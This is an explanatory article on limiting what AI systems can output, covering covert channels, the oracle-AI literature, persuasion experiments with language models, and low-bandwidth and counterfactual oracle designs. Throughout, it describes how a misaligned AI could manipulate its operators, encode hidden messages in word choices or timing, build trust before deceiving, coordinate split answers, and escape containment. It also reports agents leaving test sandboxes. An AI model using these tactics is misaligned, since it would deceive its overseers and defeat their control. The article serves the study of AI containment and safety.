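# Restricting what AI systems can output: the trade-off between safety and usefulness

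## What an output channel is and how it can be restricted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that answer questions, write documents and software, and increasingly operate other programs. They affect the rest of the world through what they send out, such as a reply on a screen, a file, or a command to another machine. An output restriction limits what a system can send out. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the 1970s, and people worried about very capable AI took it up later, partly because it might work even on a system whose inner workings nobody understands. The less a system can send out, the less harm it can do, whether the harm comes from its own bad aims or from a bad user. But each limit also prevents some useful work, because that work depends on output too.

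### What leaves, and who receives it

An output channel is any route by which an AI system's computation reaches people or machines outside it. In the familiar case, text, someone types a question, a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce more of it) generates an answer, and the person reads it. Files go further than answers because people forward them and open them later, and a file containing software can run code that its recipient never checked line by line. A tool call is a message in a set format that tells another program to do something, such as search a database, run code or send an email. Because software receives the message, it can take effect before any person has seen it. Network traffic is the broadest route. Even fetching a web page can send information out, because the system must transmit an address, and the address can contain other data.

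The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and reads its output. In a laboratory, the operator may be a single researcher. A commercial product also has users, perhaps millions, who send requests to the system but do not run it.

Some output channels are unplanned. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, contrasts a text terminal, which designers provide for communication, with a processor's cooling fan, which an AI could use to send Morse code if it controlled the fan. Security researchers call a channel like the fan a covert channel. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI systems, lists four kinds of covert channel that remain even after it forbids raw data transfers. A system can encode information in the time between its requests, in the length of its outputs, in whether it makes a request at all, and in its choice among several acceptable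 summaries or phrasings. The last kind is hard to detect by inspecting the output, because any summary the system chooses would be acceptable.

### Measuring a channel in bits

Bandwidth is how much information an output can carry, measured in bits. With *b* bits, a sender can choose among 2^*b* messages. Suppose a doctor gives an AI system a list of eight drugs and asks which to try first, and the system may reply only with a number from one to eight. The reply carries three bits, because 2³ = 8, while a yes-or-no reply would carry one bit.

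Bits add up over repeated answers. Ten replies to the doctor carry thirty bits, enough for about a billion different sequences of replies. A page of free text can carry far more, up to 12,000 bits for 2,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols.

A count of the bits an output channel can carry has to include covert routes such as timing. If a system that answers yes or no can also control in which of sixteen seconds its answer appears, the timing adds four bits, so the channel carries five bits instead of one. The count also doesn't measure how much is at stake, since a one-bit answer to "is this reactor safe to start?" can matter more than a whole novel.

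### Four things to limit

The simplest restriction limits how much the system says. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) suggested allowing only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that the system would need far longer to persuade anyone of anything. He noted that letting it give a probability to three significant figures raises the risk again, though the operators may then need fewer follow-up questions. The number of questions therefore matters as much as the size of each answer.

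Outputs can also be restricted in form. *AgenticOS* would make outputs in sensitive settings fit a template with a fixed set of permitted values, and would pad them to standard sizes so that their length reveals nothing. It would also release outside requests in batches at set times to prevent leaks through timing. The stated aim is to slow covert channels enough that they can be monitored and have little practical use, though some may remain open.

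Operators can also limit who receives the output. A full written report sent to two vetted specialists contains as many bits as the same report posted on a public website, but far fewer people can misuse it or be deceived by it.

The last limit is on whether the output acts directly. A system can be restricted to recommending a bank transfer, which a person then makes, or it can be given access to the account and make the transfer itself. A sandbox is an intermediate option, an isolated computing environment in which a model's code and actions run without affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes matter most before release, when developers are testing the system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) points out that a prudent research team will test a powerful new system heavily before using it. Containment is the broader term for all measures that keep a system from affecting anything outside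 its permitted channels.

### From yes or no to the open internet

AI systems range from oracles, which are allowed only to answer questions, to agents, which take actions themselves, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. Most real and proposed systems fit somewhere on the following scale, which runs from the tightest restriction to the loosest.

| Setting | What may leave | Rough capacity | What happens to it |
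|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no oracle | One of two answers | 1 bit per answer | A person decides whether to act |
| Oracle with set options | An item from a list, or a probability | 3 bits for eight options; about 10 for a probability to three decimal places | A person decides whether to act |
| Free-text oracle | One written answer | Thousands of bits per page | A person reads, interprets and decides |
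| Conversation | Many written answers in sequence | Grows with every turn | The person's replies shape the next message |
| Agent in a sandbox | Finished work, after many internal steps | As large as the files that the operator takes out | Actions take effect inside the sandbox only |
| Agent with internet access | Anything a networked computer can send | No practical ceiling | Actions take effect in the world at once |

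*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier scheme of this kind, in which each higher level of security puts tighter limits on both input and output.

Some steps on the scale matter more than the difference in bits suggests. In a conversation, unlike in a single long answer, the system can learn how its reader responds and adjust. An agent's outputs can take effect without a person reading them first. A sandbox can replace the reader as a barrier, but sandboxes can fail. In 2026, several of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to contain them.

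The scale also combines two properties that can vary independently: how much a system can output and whether a person stands between the output and its effects. Someone could wire a yes/no oracle to a valve, and a single bit would then open it without human review. Theorists have also proposed oracles that rely on more than a small vocabulary. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers fixed in advance, while a counterfactual oracle can write at length but is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

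### How the idea developed

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), a paper about shared computers, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Even if the customer has stopped the program from reading anything it should not, it might still pass the data it legitimately received to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem.

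He listed the ways he could think of for the program to leak data. It could write to a file that its owner would collect, or send the owner a message. It could hide data in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. A strict format for the bill would cut that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", though thirty bits are enough to distinguish a billion messages. The program could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program running at the same time could read the pattern.

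Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would certainly prevent leaks, but Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical" because it would have to cover even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can also leak. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into the remaining channels. The operating system would enforce the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating fake disk activity. Since this might take a lot of resources, a customer willing to accept some leakage could use fewer by only capping the capacity of the covert channels. The trade-off between safety and resource use was therefore present from the beginning, as was the compromise of narrowing a channel that is impractical to close.

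Lampson wanted to stop information from reaching anyone except the customer. He did not restrict the answer to the customer, since the purpose was to provide it. AI researchers later worked on a different problem, because a very capable AI system's answer could itself be dangerous.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is the best-known early statement of this worry. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and safely use the results. "I argue that confinement is intrinsically impractical," Vinge wrote. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have some 2,700 years to think for each day the masters experienced, and would surely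 come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

The thought experiment is a good one, but Vinge never specified how limited the prisoner's data access was, which matters most here. A prisoner who may write letters can communicate far more than one who may only answer yes or no to questions the masters chose, however long the prisoner thinks, and the argument gives no reason to treat the two cases alike.

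The name "oracle" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the first long treatment of the idea, defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous.

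Armstrong argued in his companion paper that oracles are worth pursuing, though still dangerous, because a safe one has a much shorter specification than an AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but all of them could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This makes the goal easier to state, but getting a system to meet it is a separate problem. Armstrong himself denied that a box alone could make a superintelligent system safe.

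Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, joined the two lines of work by stating an AI version of Lampson's problem and proposing a protocol for it. The protocol relied on what he called safe questions, which people could answer by themselves given enough time. In his example, a scientist has two equally promising possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits in one bit, and a bad answer delays the cure by three years. Few valuable questions fit this form. Yampolskiy claimed only that such a protocol might delay the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefits.

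The oracle had become practical advice by the time of *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019). At a 2018 workshop at Berkeley, participants discussed what they would do if they knew for certain that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was a decade away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist there, said he would persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build an oracle instead. It would answer only with yes, no or a probability, and would consult human knowledge through a read-only connection, without direct access to the internet. He argued that an oracle is almost certainly easier to control than an agent, and that developers might accept the restriction because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars.

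Developers built agents anyway, and the 1973 confinement problem came back. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) restates it for systems that learned their behaviour and can act strategically, rather than programs whose behaviour somebody specified. If a channel can't be removed, the advice is still to reduce its capacity as far as usefulness allows.

### Two different dangers

Output restrictions serve two purposes, which discussions often conflate. One is to protect the people who read the output from a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. Russell pointed out that an innocent-looking goal could produce such aims. An oracle built to give accurate answers in reasonable time has an incentive to acquire more computing power and to influence its questioners to ask only easy questions, though neither aim is in its instructions.

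The other purpose is to prevent misuse. A system that does exactly what its user asks may explain how to culture a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Here the danger comes from the person reading the output, and the victims are third parties who never see it.

Keeping a system off the internet helps against both misalignment and misuse, because an agent without a connection can't attack anyone's network, whether on its own initiative or for a user. Other restrictions help mainly with one of the two. Limiting an oracle to one-bit answers makes it hard for a misaligned oracle to manipulate its operator, but a patient user can still ask twenty yes/no questions, and twenty answers are enough to single out one recipe from a million. Against misuse, developers rely more on vetting users and on output filters, which are separate programs that block or divert a model's output before it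 reaches the user. But a filter that looks for dangerous chemistry will let through a misaligned system's well-argued recommendation to buy it more computers.

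## How answers alone can do harm, and what a narrower channel prevents

Suppose an AI system runs on a machine with no network connection, nobody can learn anything from its timing or power use, and its only output is answers that a person reads. The system can't break into a computer or move money, but it can still do harm because people ask questions in order to act on the answers.

### Routes from an answer to harm

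People have worried most about persuasion. A system that could pursue its aims better with more computing power or an internet connection might argue its operator into providing them. Armstrong pointed out in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that altruistic operators are vulnerable too, since a superintelligent oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease, along with whatever the particular operator happens to want. It could also play on rivalries inside the organisation that runs it. Restricting the system to "yes" and "no" leaves it no room to make an argument, an offer or a threat, but its answers still carry authority. If the operator asks "would it be safe to connect you to the internet?", a one-bit answer is enough to persuade them.

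A long answer can also carry a concealed message for somebody other than the operator. Suppose a report on crop yields has 200 places where either of two words, such as "big" or "large", would work equally well. Those choices can encode 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of ordinary computer text, and the report would still read normally. The recipient has to know the code, so this trick doesn't work on the operator, but it matters if the report later reaches an accomplice, another copy of the system, or software that processes the text. Narrowing the channel works very well against this, because concealment requires several acceptable answers to choose among, and a question with eight possible replies has only one if just one is right. The system could then send a hidden signal only by giving wrong answers, which someone might notice, although small amounts of information can still leak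 over many questions.

Some advice does harm because nobody can foresee the effects of following it. Armstrong worried about brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". Suppose engineers build a water-treatment plant from an oracle's complete design, understanding most of it but not all. The plant works, but years later the part they didn't understand causes trouble. The oracle need not have intended this. If its designers rewarded it only for the purity of the water, it had no reason to avoid a poisonous by-product. Predictions can have unforeseen effects too, since some come true only because people believe them.

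If the oracle may only choose among eight plants that human engineers designed, its answer is too small to contain a design, so the oracle can't hide a poison pill in one. It can still pick the worst of the eight for reasons the engineers can't see, but the operator risks nothing worse than that plant. Narrowing the channel does less to prevent dependence, another of Armstrong's worries, in which an oracle becomes so important to the economy that people dare not switch it off. For example, a yes/no oracle that was always right about drug trials would be very hard to give up.

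Finally, an answer can mislead even when everything in it is true. For example, a buyer might ask which of two suppliers is more reliable and get twelve true facts, all about delays at one supplier. If the system chose them from 100 relevant facts, it had about a million billion possible selections, or 50 bits of choice, all accurate. A bare verdict that only names a supplier leaves no room for this selection, but it also removes facts that might have helped the buyer spot a bad verdict. Narrowing the channel therefore makes operators harder to mislead, but also less able to tell when they have been misled.

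### Counting harmful messages

A simple argument suggests that a narrow enough channel should be safe however clever the system is. Suppose that of all the messages a system might send, one in 2³⁰, roughly one in a billion, would do serious harm if the operator read it. A channel of *b* bits can carry 2^*b* different messages, so on average 2^*b* × 2⁻³⁰ = 2^(*b* − 30) of them are harmful. For a 10-bit channel this average is 2⁻²⁰, so operators who set up a million such channels should expect about one harmful message among all the messages those channels could carry. A 40-bit channel can carry 2¹⁰ harmful messages on average, or about 1,000.

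A misaligned system would search for the thousand harmful messages among the trillion that 40 bits allow. Their rarity would protect the operator only if the system picked its messages at random. A 10-bit channel probably contains no harmful messages to find, so its safety doesn't depend on the system being honest or stupid. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of harmful messages, and at around 30 bits the channel goes from probably containing none to probably containing some.

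The weak point is the assumption that harmful messages are spread at random, so that the one-in-a-billion figure applies to every channel. Most possible strings of characters are harmless gibberish, but the messages in a short channel are there because someone intends to act on them. Suppose a hospital asks whether a batch of donated blood is free of a virus. The answer is one bit, and the formula predicts 2⁻²⁹ harmful messages, about one in 500 million. If the blood is infected, one of the two possible answers could kill people, so the correct fraction of harmful messages is a half.

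The effect of a short answer therefore depends on the question. The counting argument works for harmful outputs that need length, such as a persuasive essay, a hidden set of instructions or a booby-trapped design, but it fails for decisions, where the operator has already arranged for a short answer to have large consequences.

People can also inspect a short list. An operator can read all 1,024 messages of a 10-bit channel in advance and remove any that would be dangerous to follow. Reading the messages of a 40-bit channel at one per second would take about 35,000 years. But inspection helps only where people can recognise a dangerous option, and the hospital asked its question because it could not recognise one.

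### The case for throttling

Armstrong argued that limiting an oracle's output, which he called throttling, would slow down social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past safeguards. Social engineering usually takes a lot of conversation, and he would allow the oracle only three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". He had analysed throttling at greater length with Sandberg and Bostrom in *Thinking inside the box*, and saw it as one layer among several, alongside physical isolation and resetting the oracle after each run so that it couldn't carry out long plans. He expected less from limiting its input, because a superintelligent oracle could deduce a great deal from any question.

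Armstrong also admitted that throttling doesn't stop an oracle from using the content of its answers to manipulate people and push human development in certain directions. Even "undetermined" could be used to do this. Suppose a ministry asks about twenty lines of energy research, one at a time, whether each is likely to produce useful results within a decade. The oracle could answer "undetermined" to all except the one that suits its own aims, leading the ministry to fund that one. Someone might eventually discover a false "no", but the ministry couldn't tell a dishonest "undetermined" from an honest one. Removing the option would only force the oracle to guess when it didn't know.

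This is a serious concession, and limiting the oracle's output further doesn't solve the problem. An oracle whose answers never influenced anybody would be perfectly safe, but nobody would have a reason to build it.

### A human in the box

For years, the best-known evidence on how hard it is to persuade an operator through a wide channel was a handful of games. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, played the part of a boxed AI, and volunteers played the gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out. A gatekeeper who refused won $10. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five attempts, and Armstrong inferred that a real superintelligence would do much better.

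The games are weak evidence because one player made only five attempts, and the gatekeepers knew that no AI would escape, whatever they decided. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, so nobody else can judge which arguments worked or whether they would work on someone with more than $10 to lose. The players could also argue freely, so the results don't apply to an oracle that may only say yes or no. The games show that a sensible person might open the box, but not much more.

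### Conversation against a fixed message

Language models have made much better experiments possible. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports one of the largest. The researchers had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

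A side comparison bears on channel width because some participants only read a fixed message of 200 words. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both, and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 message alone moved opinions by about 6.9 points, roughly two thirds as much as the conversation. Removing the back-and-forth therefore reduced the effect only moderately, but 200 words is still a wide channel, around 7,000 bits on the measure used earlier for a page of text.

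The same experiments suggest why more words persuade more. The researchers gave the models eight strategies. The most effective, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point. If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, limiting the length of answers directly reduces it.

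Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much selecting among replies increases persuasion. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade most. The reader saw only that reply. Selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points on average for the open-source models, although choosing one reply from twelve takes fewer than four bits of information. One small model went from about 6 points to 9 and caught up with a version of GPT-4o.

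*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that a six-turn conversation persuaded no better than a single generic message. In its two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. The treatments generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point difference between formats, so they should have detected a gap as large as the British one.

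The most likely explanation is that a conversation persuades more than a single message only when it conveys more content. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in every format, and their participants spent at most a few minutes on them, so the conversations probably added little to the message. This explanation fits both results, though neither team tested it directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between one-shot and interactive formats, but it had only eight results for one-shot formats and four for interactive ones, too few to settle the question.

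### One bit of advice

Two hundred words is far more than a strict oracle would get. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much closer to the oracle's. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. GPT-4.5 then advised each student on five of them. The last of the five was always the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always backed the wrong answer. About half of the students could chat with the model for up to five minutes. The rest saw a single line saying that the wrong answer was correct.

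Students gave up their right answer 42% of the time after the chat and 17% of the time after the single line. The single line conveyed only a choice between two answers, which is one bit, so cutting the channel from a conversation to one bit removed more than half of the effect. The remaining 17% is still worrying, because by the formula the researchers used for random switching in an earlier experiment, only about 2.5% of students this confident would have changed their answer by chance.

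The advice worked better when earlier advice had been correct. Among students who had first received four correct pieces of advice, and had learned after each one that it was correct, the chat succeeded 67% of the time and the single line 25%. After four wrong pieces of advice, the rates were 21% and 6%. A misaligned oracle could exploit this by answering honestly until it got a question that mattered to it, and limiting its answers to one bit wouldn't prevent this.

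Students who never learned the right answers did not adjust to the model's accuracy. In the chat, a model that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a problem for oracles, because operators mostly ask about things they don't know, and it is one reason to prefer questions whose answers someone can check.

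In at least one case, narrowing the channel did not reduce the influence of an AI's advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people advice and then asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five. Of those who read a ChatGPT argument for pushing, 70% approved of it, compared with 27% of those who read an argument against. When the researchers cut the argument and left one sentence of advice, approval was 77% after advice to push and 23% after advice not to. That is a gap of 54 points from a single bit of information, and the researchers detected no additional effect from giving reasons.

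Krügel and colleagues suggest that people seize on any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. They tested only one hypothetical dilemma, and they counted only participants who could recall the advice afterwards, which may have raised the figures. Still, their participants followed whatever advice they got on a hard choice, whereas the students who were confident and right mostly resisted a bare assertion and had to be persuaded with arguments. Someone who consults an oracle is more likely to be facing a hard choice, so a narrow channel probably gives the least protection on the questions people most want to ask.

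### Misleading with true statements

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the effect of selective truth. Its four experiments involved 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When GPT-4o argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, and belief rose by 4.55 points.

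That is only partly a gain for honesty. In about 15% of the conversations under the accuracy rule, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Where it did argue as instructed, 64% of the original effect remained. An automated fact-check rated only 5.9% of its claims as false, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. The model picked suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

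The conversations in that experiment averaged about twelve checkable claims each, and an output filter that tested every claim would have passed nearly all of them. A tight limit on length would leave less room for paltering, though none of these experiments tested one. Paltering may also be harder to correct, because it leaves far fewer false claims to rebut. When the model had been free to lie, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims brought belief below where it had started.

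Training can help when a system's developers want it to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy in about a fifth of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The comparison has limited value for a sealed oracle, because the worry there is that training didn't produce the intended aims.

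### From opinions to actions

An operator who agrees with an oracle still has to act before any harm follows. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act, using 14,779 British adults and real petitions, which participants signed with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

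The strategies that changed opinions most were not the most effective at changing behaviour. Supplying facts was one of the best ways to shift opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. This weakens the argument that a length limit protects people by cutting the number of claims, since persuading people to act may take fewer words, or different ones. The researchers warn that earlier comparisons between conversations and static messages may not carry over to behaviour, and their own studies tested only conversations.

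Another limitation of nearly all these experiments is that the researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group used a version instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In a different group, a single open conversation about the policy moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated the effects at 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

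The hidden persuasion was limited mostly by a lack of opportunities. Even after the researchers added features that nudged people towards economic topics, 40% of the group never saw the policy mentioned. This is somewhat encouraging for a sealed oracle. Operators who ask only about the shapes of proteins give it few chances to argue for anything else, so they can protect themselves by limiting their questions as well as its answers. But if they ask whether the oracle should have more computers, they have raised the subject themselves, and the open conversation is the better guide to what could follow.

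## Two designs for a safer question-answering system

The persuasion experiments measured particular language models, and a later system could be much more persuasive. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoided this uncertainty by assuming the worst. In their model, an operator asks a question, and the oracle chooses one output from everything it could send, aiming to maximise a numerical reward. Most outputs end the exchange and earn some reward. At least one, labelled *e*, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which earns it the maximum reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't specify *e*, which could be a bribe, a threat, or an excellent answer whose consequences later lead to release. They assume the oracle is clever enough to find *e* and, left to itself, will always choose it. They also assume that its containment is otherwise perfect, so it can get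 out only through its answers.

Real oracles might be less hostile and less capable than this one. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the assumption because a design that works against this oracle should also work against a weaker one. That is reasonable for manipulation, but a weaker oracle can also give a harmful answer by mistake, a danger the model leaves out.

The low-bandwidth oracle's short list of answers makes *e* impossible to send, while the counterfactual oracle's reward makes *e* worthless to it.

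### Choosing from a short list

The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle write a list *L* of permitted answers before asking any questions, leaving out every answer that might lead to release. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter messages. Nobody knows how to make this estimate reliably, and even one bit can do harm, as in the example of the donated blood.

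The list also defines part of the question. Suppose *L* contains the names of ten companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke would give the oracle a reward of R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of answers on the list and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With ten companies, naming the best performer earns 9/9, naming the fourth best earns 6/9, and naming the worst earns 0.

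The reward must also be "episodic", meaning that the oracle tries to maximise only the reward for its current answer. An oracle that tried to maximise its total reward over a year might give an answer that scored poorly this week if it made the operators more trusting next month. It could then work towards release through a series of answers that were each on the list and harmless on their own. With an episodic reward, the oracle has no reason to give up reward on one answer to gain more from a later one.

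Operators read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they know the outcome, so the answer can change the outcome. Suppose that, if the oracle said nothing, Company A's shares would rise by 5%, B's by 4% and C's by 2.5%. If naming a company adds half a percentage point because some investors follow the oracle, A is still the only answer that earns the full reward, since B would reach only 4.5%. But if naming a company adds three points, B would reach 7% and C 5.5%, both above A's 5%, so the oracle would earn the full reward whichever of the three it named, and its answer would determine which company wins.

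Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". For such a question, the answer with the highest expected reward when the oracle returns a blank also has the highest expected reward when the oracle gives an answer. Operators have to judge whether a question qualifies before they ask it, which requires a good idea of how people will react.

For some questions, nobody can score the answer without comparing it with an alternative. If a foundation asks which of fifty research projects to fund and then funds only the one the oracle names, it can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The judgement can be entirely subjective, so the oracle can help with aims that nobody has managed to define. But the foundation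 pays for an extra project every time, and it shouldn't tell the judges which project the oracle chose, in case they favour it.

### Many short answers

Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, and the operators can inspect them all. But they will read the two messages together, and nobody has judged the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible combinations to be safe.

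Suppose one of these combinations, message 19 from one oracle followed by message 7 from the other, would lead the operators to release both oracles. Neither message has any effect alone. If both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when the operators read the full answer, each does best by sending its half of the dangerous message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to finish with one oracle before starting the other. If the operators can check the first five bits separately, they can reward the oracle that supplied them, shut it down, and only then ask the other for the rest. An oracle that already has its reward gains nothing from a later release. Some questions can be split this way. To find one contaminated sample among 1,024, a laboratory could sort them into 32 batches of 32, ask which batch contains it, and test a mixture of that batch's samples before asking which sample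 it is. A ten-bit password can't be split because the operators can't check its first five bits separately.

An oracle that gives *q* answers of *b* bits each can release up to *qb* bits in total. Resetting the oracle between questions doesn't reduce the total, because the operators keep the answers. Someone who trusts messages of up to 30 bits and asks one yes/no question a day will pass that limit after a month.

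A user can obtain any computer program through yes/no questions. They describe the program they want, ask whether its first bit is a 1, and repeat the question for each later bit. A one-kilobyte program takes 8,192 answers, which a script asking one question per second would collect in under two and a half hours. Limiting answers to one bit therefore gives little protection against a patient user who wants a harmful program, or against a misaligned oracle whose operators run the program it has produced.

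However, nobody can check whether the first bit should be a 1 until the program is complete, so these questions break the rule that operators must verify each answer before going on. Most of the safety comes from that rule and from a cap on the number of questions, and very little from the one-bit limit. Both measures make the oracle slower to use, and its short answers are already less valuable than longer ones.

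### Answering as if nobody will read it

A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length. Someone asks it to forecast *F*, a quantity that can be measured later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it writes an answer *o*. A random draw then decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before reading the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", and nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the profit figure, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

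Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as R = I_E × S(F, o). *E* is the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the value it expects. One example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose the profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A forecast of 5 is always off by 5, so its average score is −25. A forecast of 10 is right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so its average score is −50.

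In general, the average squared error equals the variance of *F* plus (E(F) − o)², where E(F) is the expected value of *F*. The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when it reports E(F). Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* gives a proper scoring rule, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), and g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule apart from a term that the forecaster can't affect. Some natural formulas don't work. If the penalty is the size of the error, every forecast from 0 to 10 in the example has an average penalty of 5, so the forecaster could report any of them.

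The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score if one happens. It can't change the probability, so it does best by answering E(F|E), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. (The first E means "expected value" and the second means the erasure.) An answer that nobody reads can't influence *F*, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effects. This makes *e* worthless to the oracle, because people read it only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

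Making the draw after the answer also keeps the system from behaving well only on the cases that count, because it can't predict which ones will. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which people label a small random fraction of cases for training after the system has responded to them.

### A forecast that raises profits

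Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the idea with 26 invented companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the companies would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see a forecast, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a very basic neural network that took a company's identity and returned a forecast. It learned only from cases where its forecast was erased.

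For the company that would earn 6, a forecast of 6 is exactly right if nobody sees it. If the oracle's operators publish it, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecaster scored on published forecasts would correct for this, but raising the forecast to 7.8 would raise the profit to 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 would raise it to about 9.53. The forecaster would settle at 10.5, because publishing that forecast would produce a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

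In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but not when they were published. By the same formula, even if the oracle were perfectly trained, every profitable company would earn 30% more than forecast once people had read the forecast. The experiment demonstrates this loss of accuracy but doesn't test safety, because a network this simple couldn't have manipulated anyone.

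An investor would want to know about the 7.8, but for warnings, the useful forecast is the one that describes what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose a counterfactual oracle forecasts that a flood will kill 300 people, the city evacuates, and nobody dies. The forecast served its purpose, and the oracle had no incentive to soften it, because its reward never depended on what happened after people read it.

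### What unread answers cost

If the chance of an erasure is 1%, the operators lose one answer in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle could predict this, and its forecast would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. A rival firm's published forecast could cause the same problem, and the operators can't control that.

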